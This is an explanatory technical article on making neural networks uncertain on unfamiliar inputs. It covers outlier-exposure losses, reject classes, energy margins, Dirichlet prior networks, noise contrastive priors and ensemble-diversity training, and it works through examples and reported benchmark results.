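# Training models to be uncertain on unfamiliar inputs with generated or unlabelled examples, and why high-dimensional spaces limit the method

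## Why a trained model can be confident where it has no data

A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, learns from labelled examples. It often attaches high probabilities to its answers even on inputs unlike any of those examples. To reduce this overconfidence, developers can add unlabelled inputs to training and teach the model to spread its probability evenly over the classes for each one. These auxiliary inputs may be outliers produced by a generator or examples from a collection of real data. Any such set is finite, while the space of possible unfamiliar inputs is enormous, and most research on the technique deals with that mismatch.

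### Digits, letters and shoes

A standard small example is a classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each image, the network computes ten scores, f₀ to f₉, one per digit, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities: pₖ = e^(fₖ) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ). The prediction's confidence is the highest of these probabilities. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, even a picture of a shoe receives a distribution over digits. Google PAIR's interactive explainer *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* describes the resulting failure, in which a model classifies a shoe as a "2" with 100% confidence.

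Images from the same distribution as the labelled training data are in-distribution, and images from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detecting OOD inputs, formally requires nearly all of the other distribution's probability to lie where the training distribution's density is arbitrarily small. These densities are over pairs of an input and its label, so a handwritten "o" is OOD for a model trained on digits even if it matches a "0" stroke for stroke, because the pair of that image and the label "o" never occurs in the digit data. A detector that receives only pixels cannot distinguish that letter from a "0".

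OOD inputs are near if they resemble the training data and far if they don't. For a model trained on digits, a letter is near and a landscape photograph is far. Whether the shoe counts as near or far is partly a matter of convention. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the same benchmark, counts a set of small greyscale clothing pictures as near for MNIST, because the two share a background style, and as far for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. ImageNet's thousand classes make resemblance hard to judge, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD test sets by how poorly existing detectors did on them.

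Low confidence can have two causes. A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is ambiguous, and more examples like it would not resolve the ambiguity. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which *JUCAL* (2026) describes as coming from randomness in the process that produces the data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data in the right place would reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to both. A single confidence value doesn't distinguish them, since an even split between 4 and 9 could come from either.

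*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds the distinction between the two contradictory and proposes a replacement. *Position* (2025) gives a case where two accepted definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. If only two models remain plausible and they make opposite predictions, epistemic uncertainty is at its greatest when defined as disagreement between models, but small when defined as the number of plausible models. Epistemic uncertainty about the shoe is high under both definitions, because many networks fit the digits equally well but differ on the shoe.

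### What ordinary training leaves open

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the average negative log-likelihood, which is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, equal probabilities over ten digits give 2.3, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The average includes only training images. The network uses the same weights for every input, so training on digits does change its output for shoes, but nothing in the objective pushes that output towards uncertainty. Google PAIR notes that there are generally no constraints on a model's predictions away from its training data.

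A network small enough to work by hand shows how much freedom remains. Let x be one measurement of a digit, say the width of its loop, and let the training data consist of a "1" at x = 1 and a "0" at x = 3. The network has two hidden units of the common ReLU type (rectified linear unit), which passes on a positive input and returns zero otherwise:

h₁ = max(0, x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x − 3).

The score for "0" is 3h₁ + w·h₂, where w is a weight, and the score for "1" is always 3. The gap g is the score for "0" minus the score for "1". With two classes, the softmax gives "0" a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−g)). The gap is −3 at x = 1 and +3 at x = 3, so the model gives the correct class a probability of 95.3% on each training example. Since h₂ is zero at both points, every value of w gives the same training loss.

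| x | Prediction with w = −2 | Prediction with w = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training example) | "1", 95.3% | "1", 95.3% |
| 3 (training example) | "0", 95.3% | "0", 95.3% |
| 6 | "0", 99.8% | undecided, 50% |
| 10 | "0", 99.995% | "1", 98.2% |
| 16 | "0", 99.99999% | "1", 99.995% |

At x = 16, both networks are almost certain, but they give opposite answers. Ensembles, which combine several models, make use of this kind of disagreement. The usual preference for small weights doesn't help, because it would drive w to zero and make the gap grow even faster, by 3 for every unit of x.

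### Why confidence grows with distance in ReLU networks

The growth in the table occurs in ReLU classifiers generally. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU classifier's confidence tends to 1 as an input moves away from the origin along almost any ray. The argument has four steps.

1. Each hidden unit is either on or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off units the network is affine, meaning that every class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region with flat sides, and there are finitely many such regions.
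2. Take an input x and scale it to αx with α growing. If the ray left a region and later returned, convexity would place the whole stretch in between inside that region, which is a contradiction. The ray therefore visits each region at most once, and since the regions are finite in number it ends in one that stretches to infinity.
3. In that last region the score of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, with vₖ and aₖ fixed. The class with the largest vₖ·x eventually leads, and its gap over every rival grows in proportion to α.
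4. The leader's probability is 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−gap)), with one term in the sum for each rival. Every term goes to zero, so the probability goes to 1.

The proof requires that no two classes have the same vector vₖ within a region. The left side of the small example doesn't meet this condition. Below x = 1 both hidden units are off and both scores are constant, so the gap stays at −3 and confidence stays at 95.3% instead of approaching 1. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) draw the case of three classes as three lines over one axis. Far along the axis, the steepest line is the highest, and confidence levels off below 1 only where two lines tie for steepest. They consider it highly unlikely that such ties occur in every unbounded region unless training enforces them.

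Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by a constant before the softmax, only delays the effect, because a growing gap divided by a constant still grows. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà obtained the same limit by scaling only one feature, under a similar condition on the weights. They also showed that several popular uncertainty scores, including ensemble-based ones, settle to fixed values far from the data instead of rising further.

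The cause is the architecture, not classification itself, because other kinds of model behave differently. In a radial basis function network, each score is a sum of bumps that are centred on training points and fade with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that this network's probabilities become nearly equal far from the training data. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports experiments in which fully connected ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities on OOD data, while nonparametric Bayesian models stayed near 0.5 on the same two-class problems.

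It is less clear how far the result extends beyond plain ReLU networks. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) notes that the theory does not automatically extend to the smooth activation functions now in use, though a network trained for the paper with one such function, GELU, also diverged on both sides of its data. By contrast, *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that infinitely wide, fully connected networks with at least one layer normalisation have bounded outputs no matter how far the input lies from the data. Bounded outputs keep confidence below 100%, but in a two-class model a gap of 10 between the scores already gives 99.995%.

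### Images live in a box

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely and the theorem does not directly apply to it. Hein and colleagues still found overconfident predictions within this range. They took random noise images and scaled each one up until an ordinarily trained network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for the digit classifier and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, so the researchers projected them back into it. Confidence remained above 95% on 98.7% of the images for the digit classifier and on 99.9% for CIFAR-10.

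Some inputs, such as time, are unbounded. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) predict a patient's disease stage from a brain scan and a point in time. Their training data cover 2005 to 2008, and their later test data run to 2025. They prove that ReLU classifiers become overconfident on long-range predictions.

The failure is milder on everyday unfamiliar images than the theorem might suggest. The digit classifier of Hein and colleagues had a mean confidence of 0.991 on digits, 0.821 on handwritten letters, 0.654 on clothing and 0.463 on smoothed noise. Confidence fell as the images became stranger, but it stayed far above 0.1, which would be complete uncertainty with ten classes. The level also depends on the model and the kind of noise. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting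 Out-of-Distribution Samples*, cite 91% confidence on random noise for another digit classifier. The worst cases are also higher than these averages. When Hein and colleagues searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the most confident point, mean confidence rose to 1.000.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, make the strongest case that confidence falls systematically on unfamiliar inputs. Across eight image and text datasets, they measured how easily a small model could tell shifted inputs from training inputs. The easier they were to tell apart, the closer the main network's predictions came to the best constant guess, which for a classifier is the class frequencies in the training data. They attribute this to a poor match between unfamiliar inputs and the directions in which the trained weights respond, which shrinks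 the signal from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output.

This does not contradict the theorem. Hein and colleagues move an input far from the training data by making it larger, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly rotate images, add noise to them or change their style, and their theory assumes inputs of limited size. Kang and colleagues also report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered deliberately to mislead the network. The drift towards caution is useful on average, but it gives no guarantee, since someone searching for exceptions can find them.

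### The remedy and what is unsupervised about it

If training does not determine the model's output on unfamiliar inputs, the direct response is to include such inputs in training. In 2017, Lee and colleagues trained on inputs from outside the labelled data as well as on the labelled data itself, and penalised any departure from equal class probabilities on the outside inputs (the confidence loss). The digit classifier, for example, would be trained to give every digit a probability of 0.1 when shown an image of a shoe.

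In the one-dimensional example, adding a single auxiliary input at x = 10 with the target "50% each" makes the loss depend on w. The loss is now lowest at w ≈ −3.43, which makes the gap at x = 10 zero without changing the predictions on the two training examples. At x = 20, however, the same network predicts "1" with 98.6% confidence. The auxiliary input constrains the prediction at x = 10, but predictions elsewhere still depend on how the network extrapolates.

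The method is unsupervised only in the sense that nobody assigns classes to the auxiliary inputs, which all share one target fixed in advance. The ordinary part of the training still uses labelled data, and someone must check that the auxiliary inputs lie outside the known classes. That check takes work even for public datasets. When Yang and colleagues used a set of small photographs as OOD test data for CIFAR-10, they first had to remove 1,207 images that showed CIFAR-10 classes.

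### Measures of success

Negative log-likelihood is both a training loss and a test score, and it penalizes confident errors heavily. Computing it requires a correct class, so it cannot score a digit classifier's prediction on an image of a shoe. For OOD inputs, researchers usually measure detection instead. They give each input an OOD score, such as the model's confidence with the sign reversed, and test how well the score separates OOD inputs from in-distribution ones.

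AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution input. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the detector's error rate on one group when it correctly identifies 95% of the other. For the digit classifier of Hein and colleagues, AUROC was 88.3% against letters and 97.2% against clothing. At the threshold that accepted 95% of digits, the detector also accepted 37.4% of letters and 12.1% of clothing images.

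Papers differ on whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs count as "positive". *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which popularised training on large sets of real auxiliary data, counts OOD inputs as positive. Its FPR95 is therefore the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Many other papers count in-distribution inputs as positive, including those by Lee and colleagues and Hein and colleagues, and the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025). The OpenOOD benchmark switched from in-distribution as positive in 2022 to OOD as positive in version 1.5.

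The choice of positive class doesn't affect AUROC, but it can change FPR95 a great deal. Suppose that one letter in ten looks exactly like a digit and that the detector separates the other nine perfectly. AUROC is then 95%. If digits are the positive class, a threshold that accepts 95% of them also accepts 95% of the look-alikes, which is 9.5% of all letters, so FPR95 is 9.5%. If letters are the positive class, a threshold that catches 95% of them must catch half of the look-alikes. It therefore also flags half of all digits, so FPR95 is 50%.

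## What the model is trained to output on unlabelled novel inputs

The confidence loss adds one term to ordinary classifier training. Lee and colleagues define it as

E_in[−log q_y(x)] + λ · E_out[KL(U ‖ q(x))].

Here qₖ(x) is the probability that the network gives to class k, y is the correct class, U is the distribution that gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, and λ is a weight that the developer sets. The first average runs over the labelled data and the second over the auxiliary inputs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In this case it equals

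KL(U ‖ q) = −log K − (1/K) Σₖ log qₖ,

which is zero when all classes are equally probable. If the digit classifier calls a shoe a "2" with 99.1% probability and gives each other digit 0.1%, the penalty is 3.9. Nearly all of it comes from the nine tiny probabilities, because −log q grows without limit as q approaches zero.

Lee and colleagues thought the extra term might reduce accuracy on the known classes, but it did not. A CIFAR-10 classifier scored 80.6% with photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as auxiliary inputs and 80.1% without them.

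### The optimum is a ratio of densities

Suppose that the network is flexible enough to set its output at each input independently. Write p_in(x) for the density of the training distribution, p_out(x) for that of the auxiliary distribution, and p(k|x) for the true probability of class k given an in-distribution input x. Apart from a constant, input x then contributes −Σₖ wₖ log qₖ(x) to the loss, with

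wₖ = p_in(x)·p(k|x) + λ·p_out(x)/K.

The probabilities qₖ must sum to 1. Under that constraint, the sum is smallest when wₖ/qₖ is the same for every class, so each qₖ is wₖ divided by the total of the weights:

qₖ(x) = [p_in(x)·p(k|x) + λ·p_out(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + λ·p_out(x)].

The table applies this to three shapes, with ten classes. Each shape would have a 99% probability of being a "2" if it came from the digit data.

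| Input | p_in(x) : λ·p_out(x) | Optimal probability of "2" |
|---|---|---|
| A neat "2" | 100 : 1 | (0.99 + 0.001) / 1.01 = 98.1% |
| An odd scrawl | 1 : 1 | (0.99 + 0.1) / 2 = 54.5% |
| A shape that is very rare among digits | 1 : 100 | (0.99 + 10) / 101 = 10.9% |

The model's answers depend only on the ratio of the two densities, so they would be the same if both densities were a billion times smaller. An input that almost never occurs in the training data still gets an answer of 98.1% if it is a hundred times rarer among the auxiliary inputs. The loss therefore trains the model to be uncertain about inputs that are more typical of the auxiliary set than of the training set, not about rare inputs in general.

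Where both densities are zero, the formula gives 0/0. Neither average includes such an input, so the loss is the same whatever the model outputs there, and the prediction depends on the architecture and the course of training. The one-dimensional network's confident answer at x = 20 is an example.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) recommends an auxiliary distribution that is positive over the whole input range, so that the optimum exists for every input. Uniform noise meets that condition, but it makes p_out constant, so the ratio ranks inputs by p_in alone. Ranking images by estimated density is known to detect OOD images poorly. Bitterwolf and colleagues find this unsurprising, since learning to tell photographs from noise teaches a model little about photographs of other things. They also warn that the optimum applies to unlimited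 data, and that real training may approach it arbitrarily slowly.

In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the choice of auxiliary set mattered greatly. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with SVHN, a set of house-number images, as the auxiliary set, its AUROC for detecting SVHN images rose from 46.6% to 99.9%. Its AUROC for two collections of natural images that were absent from training fell from 39.6% to 31.8% and from 40.7% to 34.8%. An SVHN classifier trained with CIFAR-10 as the auxiliary set detected both collections perfectly, evidently because CIFAR-10's varied photographs were more useful than house numbers for learning to detect other photographs.

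### A reject class and an energy margin

Bitterwolf and colleagues rewrite the optimum in terms of a single quantity, the probability that an input came from the training distribution and not the auxiliary one:

p(in|x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λ·p_out(x)].

If the unfamiliar inputs the model meets in deployment come from the same distribution as the auxiliary ones, the best possible OOD score is p(in|x) with its sign reversed. A model trained with the confidence loss instead learns to combine p(in|x) with the class probabilities: qₖ(x) = p(in|x)·p(k|x) + (1 − p(in|x))/K. For example, a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 might be a hundred times more typical of the digit data than of the auxiliary set. Its optimal confidence would be 49.6%, lower than the odd scrawl's 54.5%, although the scrawl is far more likely to be an outlier.

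A reject class avoids the blend by giving the network an extra output for "none of the known classes", which is the label for every auxiliary input. At the optimum, the network assigns the reject class a probability of 1 − p(in|x), which is 1% for the ambiguous digit and 50% for the scrawl. Each known class k gets p(in|x)·p(k|x), so developers can also use the highest of these probabilities as a score that includes class information.

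The energy margin leaves the class probabilities alone and trains a different number. The energy of an input is E(x) = −log Σₖ e^(fₖ(x)), where fₖ is again the score for class k. Adding 5 to every score changes no class probability but lowers the energy by 5, so ordinary training leaves the overall level of the energy free. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) makes use of this freedom with two penalties:

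- max(0, E(x) − m_in)² for a training input, which pushes its energy below a margin m_in
- max(0, m_out − E(x))² for an auxiliary input, which pushes its energy above a higher margin m_out

Between the margins, the two squared penalties balance at E(x) = p(in|x)·m_in + (1 − p(in|x))·m_out, so the energy carries the same information as the reject class. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the optimal class probabilities stay at p(k|x). The model therefore still classifies the scrawl as a "2" with 99% confidence, and anyone who reads only the class probabilities gets no warning. The master's thesis *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023) notes that the margins and the weight of the penalties also need tuning.

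In practice the losses perform similarly. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a large, varied collection of photographs as auxiliary inputs and tested them on seven other image sets. They measured FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The mean was 53.0% for an ordinary classifier, 15.2% for the confidence loss, 18.6% for the energy margin and between 16.5% and 18.8% for the reject class, depending on the score.

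Those means combine very different results for far and near inputs. The confidence loss accepted no noise images, but it accepted 54.1% of images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, which is hardly better than the ordinary classifier's 60.4%. The reject probability alone accepted 72.0% of the CIFAR-100 images. Combining it with the class probabilities reduced that to 55.2% but raised the share of house numbers accepted from 2.4% to 7.5%. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the combined score when the test inputs are unknown, because it depends less on the choice of auxiliary set.

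One of their results suggests that some of the benefit doesn't come from the uncertainty target. They trained a classifier and a separate detector of auxiliary inputs on one shared network, and gave the classifier only its usual loss on labelled data. For CIFAR-10, the classifier's confidence became a much better OOD score, with the mean error falling from 53.0% to 29.3%. For CIFAR-100, the error barely changed.

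### Dirichlet outputs

*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) separates ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones with a network that outputs a Dirichlet distribution over lists of class probabilities. The distribution has one positive parameter αₖ for each class k. The predicted probability of class k is its mean, αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters. The larger α₀ is, the more tightly the distribution clusters around the mean.

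With only the classes "4" and "9", the parameters (50, 50) put the probability of a "4" at 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which suits a digit halfway between the two. The parameters (1, 1) have the same mean but make every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely, which suits an input that is neither digit, such as a shoe. Ordinary training fixes only the mean and leaves α₀ free. If the network computes αₖ as e^(fₖ), then log α₀ is exactly the negative of the energy, so prior networks and the energy margin train the same quantity.

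Malinin and Gales train the model with two KL divergences. For a labelled input, the target is a sharp Dirichlet concentrated on the correct class. They set its α₀ by hand, to 1,000 for digits and 100 for CIFAR-10. For an auxiliary input, the target is the flat Dirichlet with every αₖ = 1. For digits, they generated auxiliary inputs with factor analysis, a simple linear generative model, and increased its variance so that samples would fall near the edge of the data. For CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100 images.

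With confidence as the score, the prior network separated CIFAR-10 from Tiny ImageNet, another set of small photographs, with an AUROC of 94.3%, up from 87.5% for the comparison network. Using the Dirichlet's differential entropy, which measures how flat it is, gave 94.6%. Since confidence did almost as well, the auxiliary images, which the comparison network was not trained on, probably account for most of the gain.

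The Dirichlet made a larger difference where classes overlapped. Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to the digit images in both training and testing, then tried to detect characters from other alphabets. An ordinary network's AUROC fell from 98.8% to 58.4% using the entropy of its class probabilities as the score, while the prior network's differential entropy still gave 99.8%. But the prior network's mutual information, another measure of spread, dropped to 22.3%, well below chance.

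A flaw in the loss may explain that drop. In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), Malinin and Gales showed that the original loss fails when classes overlap. Suppose half of the digits with the same ambiguous shape are labelled "4", with target (101, 1), and half are labelled "9", with target (1, 101). Together these targets form a distribution with a peak at each extreme. The original divergence, KL(target ‖ model), penalises the model heavily for missing either peak, so the best fit is a wide Dirichlet with a small α₀, which makes ambiguous digits look like outliers.

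Reversing the divergence to KL(model ‖ target) averages the parameters instead, so the optimum becomes (51, 51), which is sharp and centred. The reversed divergence also averages the labelled and auxiliary targets where the two kinds of input overlap, so the result there again depends on the ratio of their densities. Without an added classification loss, a CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 14.7% with the original divergence and 7.5% with the reversed one, compared with 8.0% for ordinary training.

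In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers Using Generative Models* (2020), Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues generate the auxiliary inputs automatically. They use a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses inputs into short codes and reconstructs them) and a generative adversarial network (a generator trained against a second network that is trained to tell its output from real data). *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) describes one approach that uses only near outliers and another whose developers consider far outliers equally important. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) lists several methods that produce Dirichlet outputs without auxiliary inputs, including some that train one network to reproduce an ensemble's predictions.

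### Noise contrastive priors for regression

Regression models predict a number, such as a delay in minutes. There is no uniform distribution over all numbers, so "equally unsure about everything" cannot be the target, and the developer has to choose how wide the uncertainty should be. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, do this in three steps:

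1. For each input x in the current training batch, make a copy with random noise added: x̃ = x + ε.
2. Choose a wide normal distribution as the target at x̃. They centre it on the label of the original x, so the model should make a similar prediction but with much less certainty.
3. Add γ · KL(target ‖ prediction at x̃) to the usual negative log-likelihood, where γ is a weight.

The penalty is larger for predictions that are too narrow than for predictions that are too wide. If the target has a standard deviation of 1 and the prediction has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence is 47.2. If the prediction's standard deviation is 2 instead, the divergence is 0.3.

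Many noised copies fall among the training data, where the model should stay confident. They do limited harm there because the labelled examples train the model to be confident. The noised inputs follow the training distribution blurred by the noise, so they outnumber real inputs only in gaps in the data and just beyond its edges. For the rest of the input space, Hafner and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that a model that learns to be uncertain at the edges will also be uncertain farther out.

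The method also has to raise epistemic uncertainty rather than the model's estimate of the noise in the data. In the main version, the last layer's weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values, which makes the predicted mean uncertain. The penalty acts on the spread of that mean, while a separate output estimates the noise. A second version predicts the probability that an input is out-of-distribution and uses it to weight a mix of the network's prediction and the wide distribution, much like a reject class.

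Hafner and colleagues tested both versions in active learning, in which an algorithm uses the model's uncertainty to pick the next examples to label. The algorithm favours inputs with high epistemic uncertainty and low noise, because labels for those inputs are the most informative. If the model is overconfident on inputs outside its training data, the algorithm will pick poor examples.

The one-dimensional task was a sine curve with a slight slope and noise that grew with x. The algorithm could request labels only within two bands of x, and the test included points outside them. Each of the 20 runs used a different random seed, started with 10 labels and added one every 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Both networks without the noise-based penalty overfitted early. The deterministic one finished with a typical error of 1.46 and a negative log predictive density (the regression counterpart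 of negative log-likelihood) of about 130 million. The Bayesian one, which had an ordinary prior on its weights, reached 0.75 and 10.3. Both noise contrastive versions did better, as long as the noise was not too small.

The second task was to predict flight delays from eight variables. The algorithm could choose from 700,000 flights, and the test set contained 100,000 later ones. In each of 10 runs, the algorithm began with 10 labels and requested 10 more every 50 epochs. The penalty made little difference to the Bayesian network's log-density on the flights already labelled. On the test flights, the networks with the penalty did much better, while those without it got steadily worse as they overfitted. The gain in log-density held for both normal and uniform noise, with variances from 0.1 to nearly 0.6.

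The advantage disappeared when labels were plentiful. Trained on all 700,000 flights, the Bayesian network had a negative log predictive density of 4.38 with or without the penalty, and its typical error was 24.71 minutes with the penalty and 24.59 without it. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty estimates are unnecessary when the dataset is large and resembles the test data. Their results support using the method to guide data collection, but provide much less evidence of its value for a model that already has plenty of labelled data.

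### Training only the variance

The label-centred target in step 2 also affects the mean, which is the model's main prediction. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, argue that this harms accuracy, because the mean must both fit the data and reduce the penalty for overconfidence, and these goals conflict. They train the mean first and add the penalty only while training the variance.

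Their auxiliary inputs, which they call pseudo-inputs, start as copies of training examples. Gradient descent on an estimate of the data's density moves the copies into sparse regions nearby. This happens once, before the variance training, and needs no adversarial generator. A KL penalty then pulls the predicted variance at each pseudo-input towards a level the developer fixes in advance. In one demonstration, this was the highest noise level in the training data.

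On a toy curve, the model's uncertainty outside the data rose to the chosen level with pseudo-inputs and settled at an arbitrary level without them. Segonne and colleagues compared nine methods on 24 standard regression datasets, half of which had a gap cut into the training data. Noise contrastive priors never gave the most accurate mean predictions, while an ordinary Bayesian network did on eight datasets. This result supports the criticism, although Hafner and colleagues saw lower errors on flight delays when labels were scarce.

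The pseudo-input method had the best log-likelihood on only two of the 24 datasets, compared with 11 for the Bayesian network. Segonne and colleagues attribute this to the method's greater caution and consider the tradeoff acceptable for safety. They say its main limitation is that it needs a usable density estimate, and note that a poor estimate can place pseudo-inputs in uninformative regions.

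Among generative models, variational autoencoders can avoid this problem because density is easier to estimate over their short codes. Segonne and colleagues place pseudo-inputs among the codes and train the variance of the reconstructions there. *Detecting Out-of-distribution Samples via Variational Auto-encoder with Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (Ran, Xu and colleagues, 2020) instead adds noise to the images and trains the encoder to give the noisy copies a wide distribution of codes. It uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from Hafner and colleagues, to match the one in the autoencoder's loss.

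### Priors at chosen points

Bayesian neural networks usually start from a prior distribution over weights, which makes it hard to specify that a model should be unsure about a particular kind of input, such as shoes. A function-space prior applies to the model's predictions instead, and training penalises departures from it at a sample of inputs called context points.

*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses a prior that is highly uncertain at the context points and, if the functions are smooth enough, near them too. The context points are handwritten Japanese characters for a model trained on clothing pictures, and CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 model. They have the same role as the auxiliary inputs in the confidence loss, and the developer still has to choose them.

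*Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (2023) compares using these outside images as the context set with using the training images or corrupted copies of them. With the training images, the OOD detection score was 97.6% for the clothing model and 92.1% for the CIFAR-10 model. The paper reports that changing the context set can significantly improve detection and also significantly affects accuracy on the known classes.

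## Training several models to disagree on unlabelled inputs

An ensemble can express uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs without being trained towards a fixed target for them. Developers train several models on the same labelled data and measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the models' predictions on an input differ, which is called ensemble disagreement. The labels lead the models to make similar predictions on familiar inputs, but ordinary training does not encourage different predictions on other inputs. Several methods therefore add a loss term that rewards disagreement on unlabelled inputs.

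### Why ensembles agree far from their data

In the one-dimensional example, an ensemble of the networks with w = −2 and w = −4 would be undecided at x = 16, because they give opposite answers. But networks with w = −4 and w = −5 both answer "1" there with more than 99.99% probability, so an ensemble of those two would be as overconfident as either alone. *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2020) calls this failure uncertainty collapse.

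The predictions of a small ensemble can collapse to similar values by chance. If four networks' predictions at some distant input were independent draws from a normal distribution, their sample standard deviation would be less than a third of the distribution's standard deviation about 5% of the time. Larger ensembles make this rare, but they don't prevent collapse caused by a tendency that all the networks share. In the example, a preference for small weights would lead every network to predict "0" at x = 16.

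Models in an ensemble can share tendencies even when they are trained separately. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, trained small networks from different random starting weights on simple two-dimensional data and often got very similar classifiers. Jain and colleagues fitted networks to a wavy curve with training data in only two regions. Ensembles of 4 and 120 networks were both overconfident in a region with no training data.

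### Maximizing Overall Diversity

The remedy that Jain and colleagues propose, Maximizing Overall Diversity (MOD), is for regression. Each of M networks predicts a mean μₘ(x) and a noise variance. The epistemic part of the uncertainty is the variance of the means,

V(x) = (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))²,

where μ̄(x) is their average. Training minimises

L_in − γ · E_Q[V(x)].

L_in is the average negative log-likelihood on the labelled data, Q is a distribution over unlabelled inputs, and γ is a positive weight. Each training step has three parts:

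1. Draw a batch of labelled examples and compute each network's negative log-likelihood on it.
2. Draw the same number of inputs uniformly from the whole bounded input range, a choice for which Jain and colleagues give a worst-case argument.
3. Subtract γ times V at those inputs from the loss, and update every network.

The effect is easiest to see if the noise variance σ² is constant and the networks can set their outputs at each input independently. When their average prediction is correct, disagreement changes the objective at x by

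V(x) · [p_in(x)/(2σ²) − γ·q(x)],

where q is the density of Q. The networks agree where the bracket is positive and spread out where it is negative. As with the confidence loss, the result depends on a ratio of densities, but here the optimum switches abruptly from agreement to disagreement.

Unlike the confidence loss, the MOD term sets no target for the networks' outputs and only pushes them apart. If the outputs were unbounded, the loss could keep falling without limit as they separated. Jain and colleagues therefore scale the target values to a bounded interval and use bounded outputs. Even so, the amount of disagreement in an empty region depends on the output range and the course of training, and need not match the size of the model's errors there.

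The weight γ controls the trade-off. Jain and colleagues recommend the largest value that does not worsen the loss on held-out in-distribution data. On the wavy curve, γ = 3 widened the uncertainty in the empty regions and left it reasonably narrow near the data, while γ = 10 made it too wide everywhere. γ should be smaller for larger datasets. Choosing γ by held-out loss requires no OOD examples, but without them it cannot show whether the uncertainty far from the data is the right size.

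Three variants change the inputs or their weights:

- **MOD-R** gives more weight to sampled inputs that lie far from the data. The weight is the sum of squared distances to the five nearest training inputs in the current batch, divided by the largest such sum.
- **MOD-Adv** moves each sampled input one gradient step towards lower variance, where the ensemble is more likely to be overconfident. This can double the computation, and Jain and colleagues use it only for continuous inputs.
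- **MOD-in** applies the variance term to the training inputs themselves.

### What MOD achieved

Jain and colleagues used ensembles of four networks. Their DNA experiments covered 38 datasets, each measuring how strongly one protein binds to every possible sequence of eight DNA bases. They trained on only 300 sequences and repeated each experiment 10 times. One OOD test set contained the 10% of sequences with the strongest binding, and another contained sequences in which more than 80% of the bases were G or C. For age prediction, they trained on 2,000 photographs of men from Wikipedia, held out the oldest 10% of people as OOD data, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

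The table gives the mean negative log-likelihood on OOD data, where lower is better. Values can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1. Adversarial training adds training examples altered slightly to raise the loss, and negative correlation penalises correlated predictions on the training data.

| Method | DNA: strongest binding | DNA: mostly G and C | Age from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
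| Ordinary ensemble | 0.749 | −0.694 | 1.310 |
| Adversarial training | 0.744 | −0.701 | 1.235 |
| Negative correlation | 0.736 | −0.681 | 1.173 |
| MOD-in | 0.733 | −0.695 | 1.263 |
| MOD | 0.715 | −0.701 | 1.129 |
| MOD-R | 0.723 | −0.696 | 1.185 |
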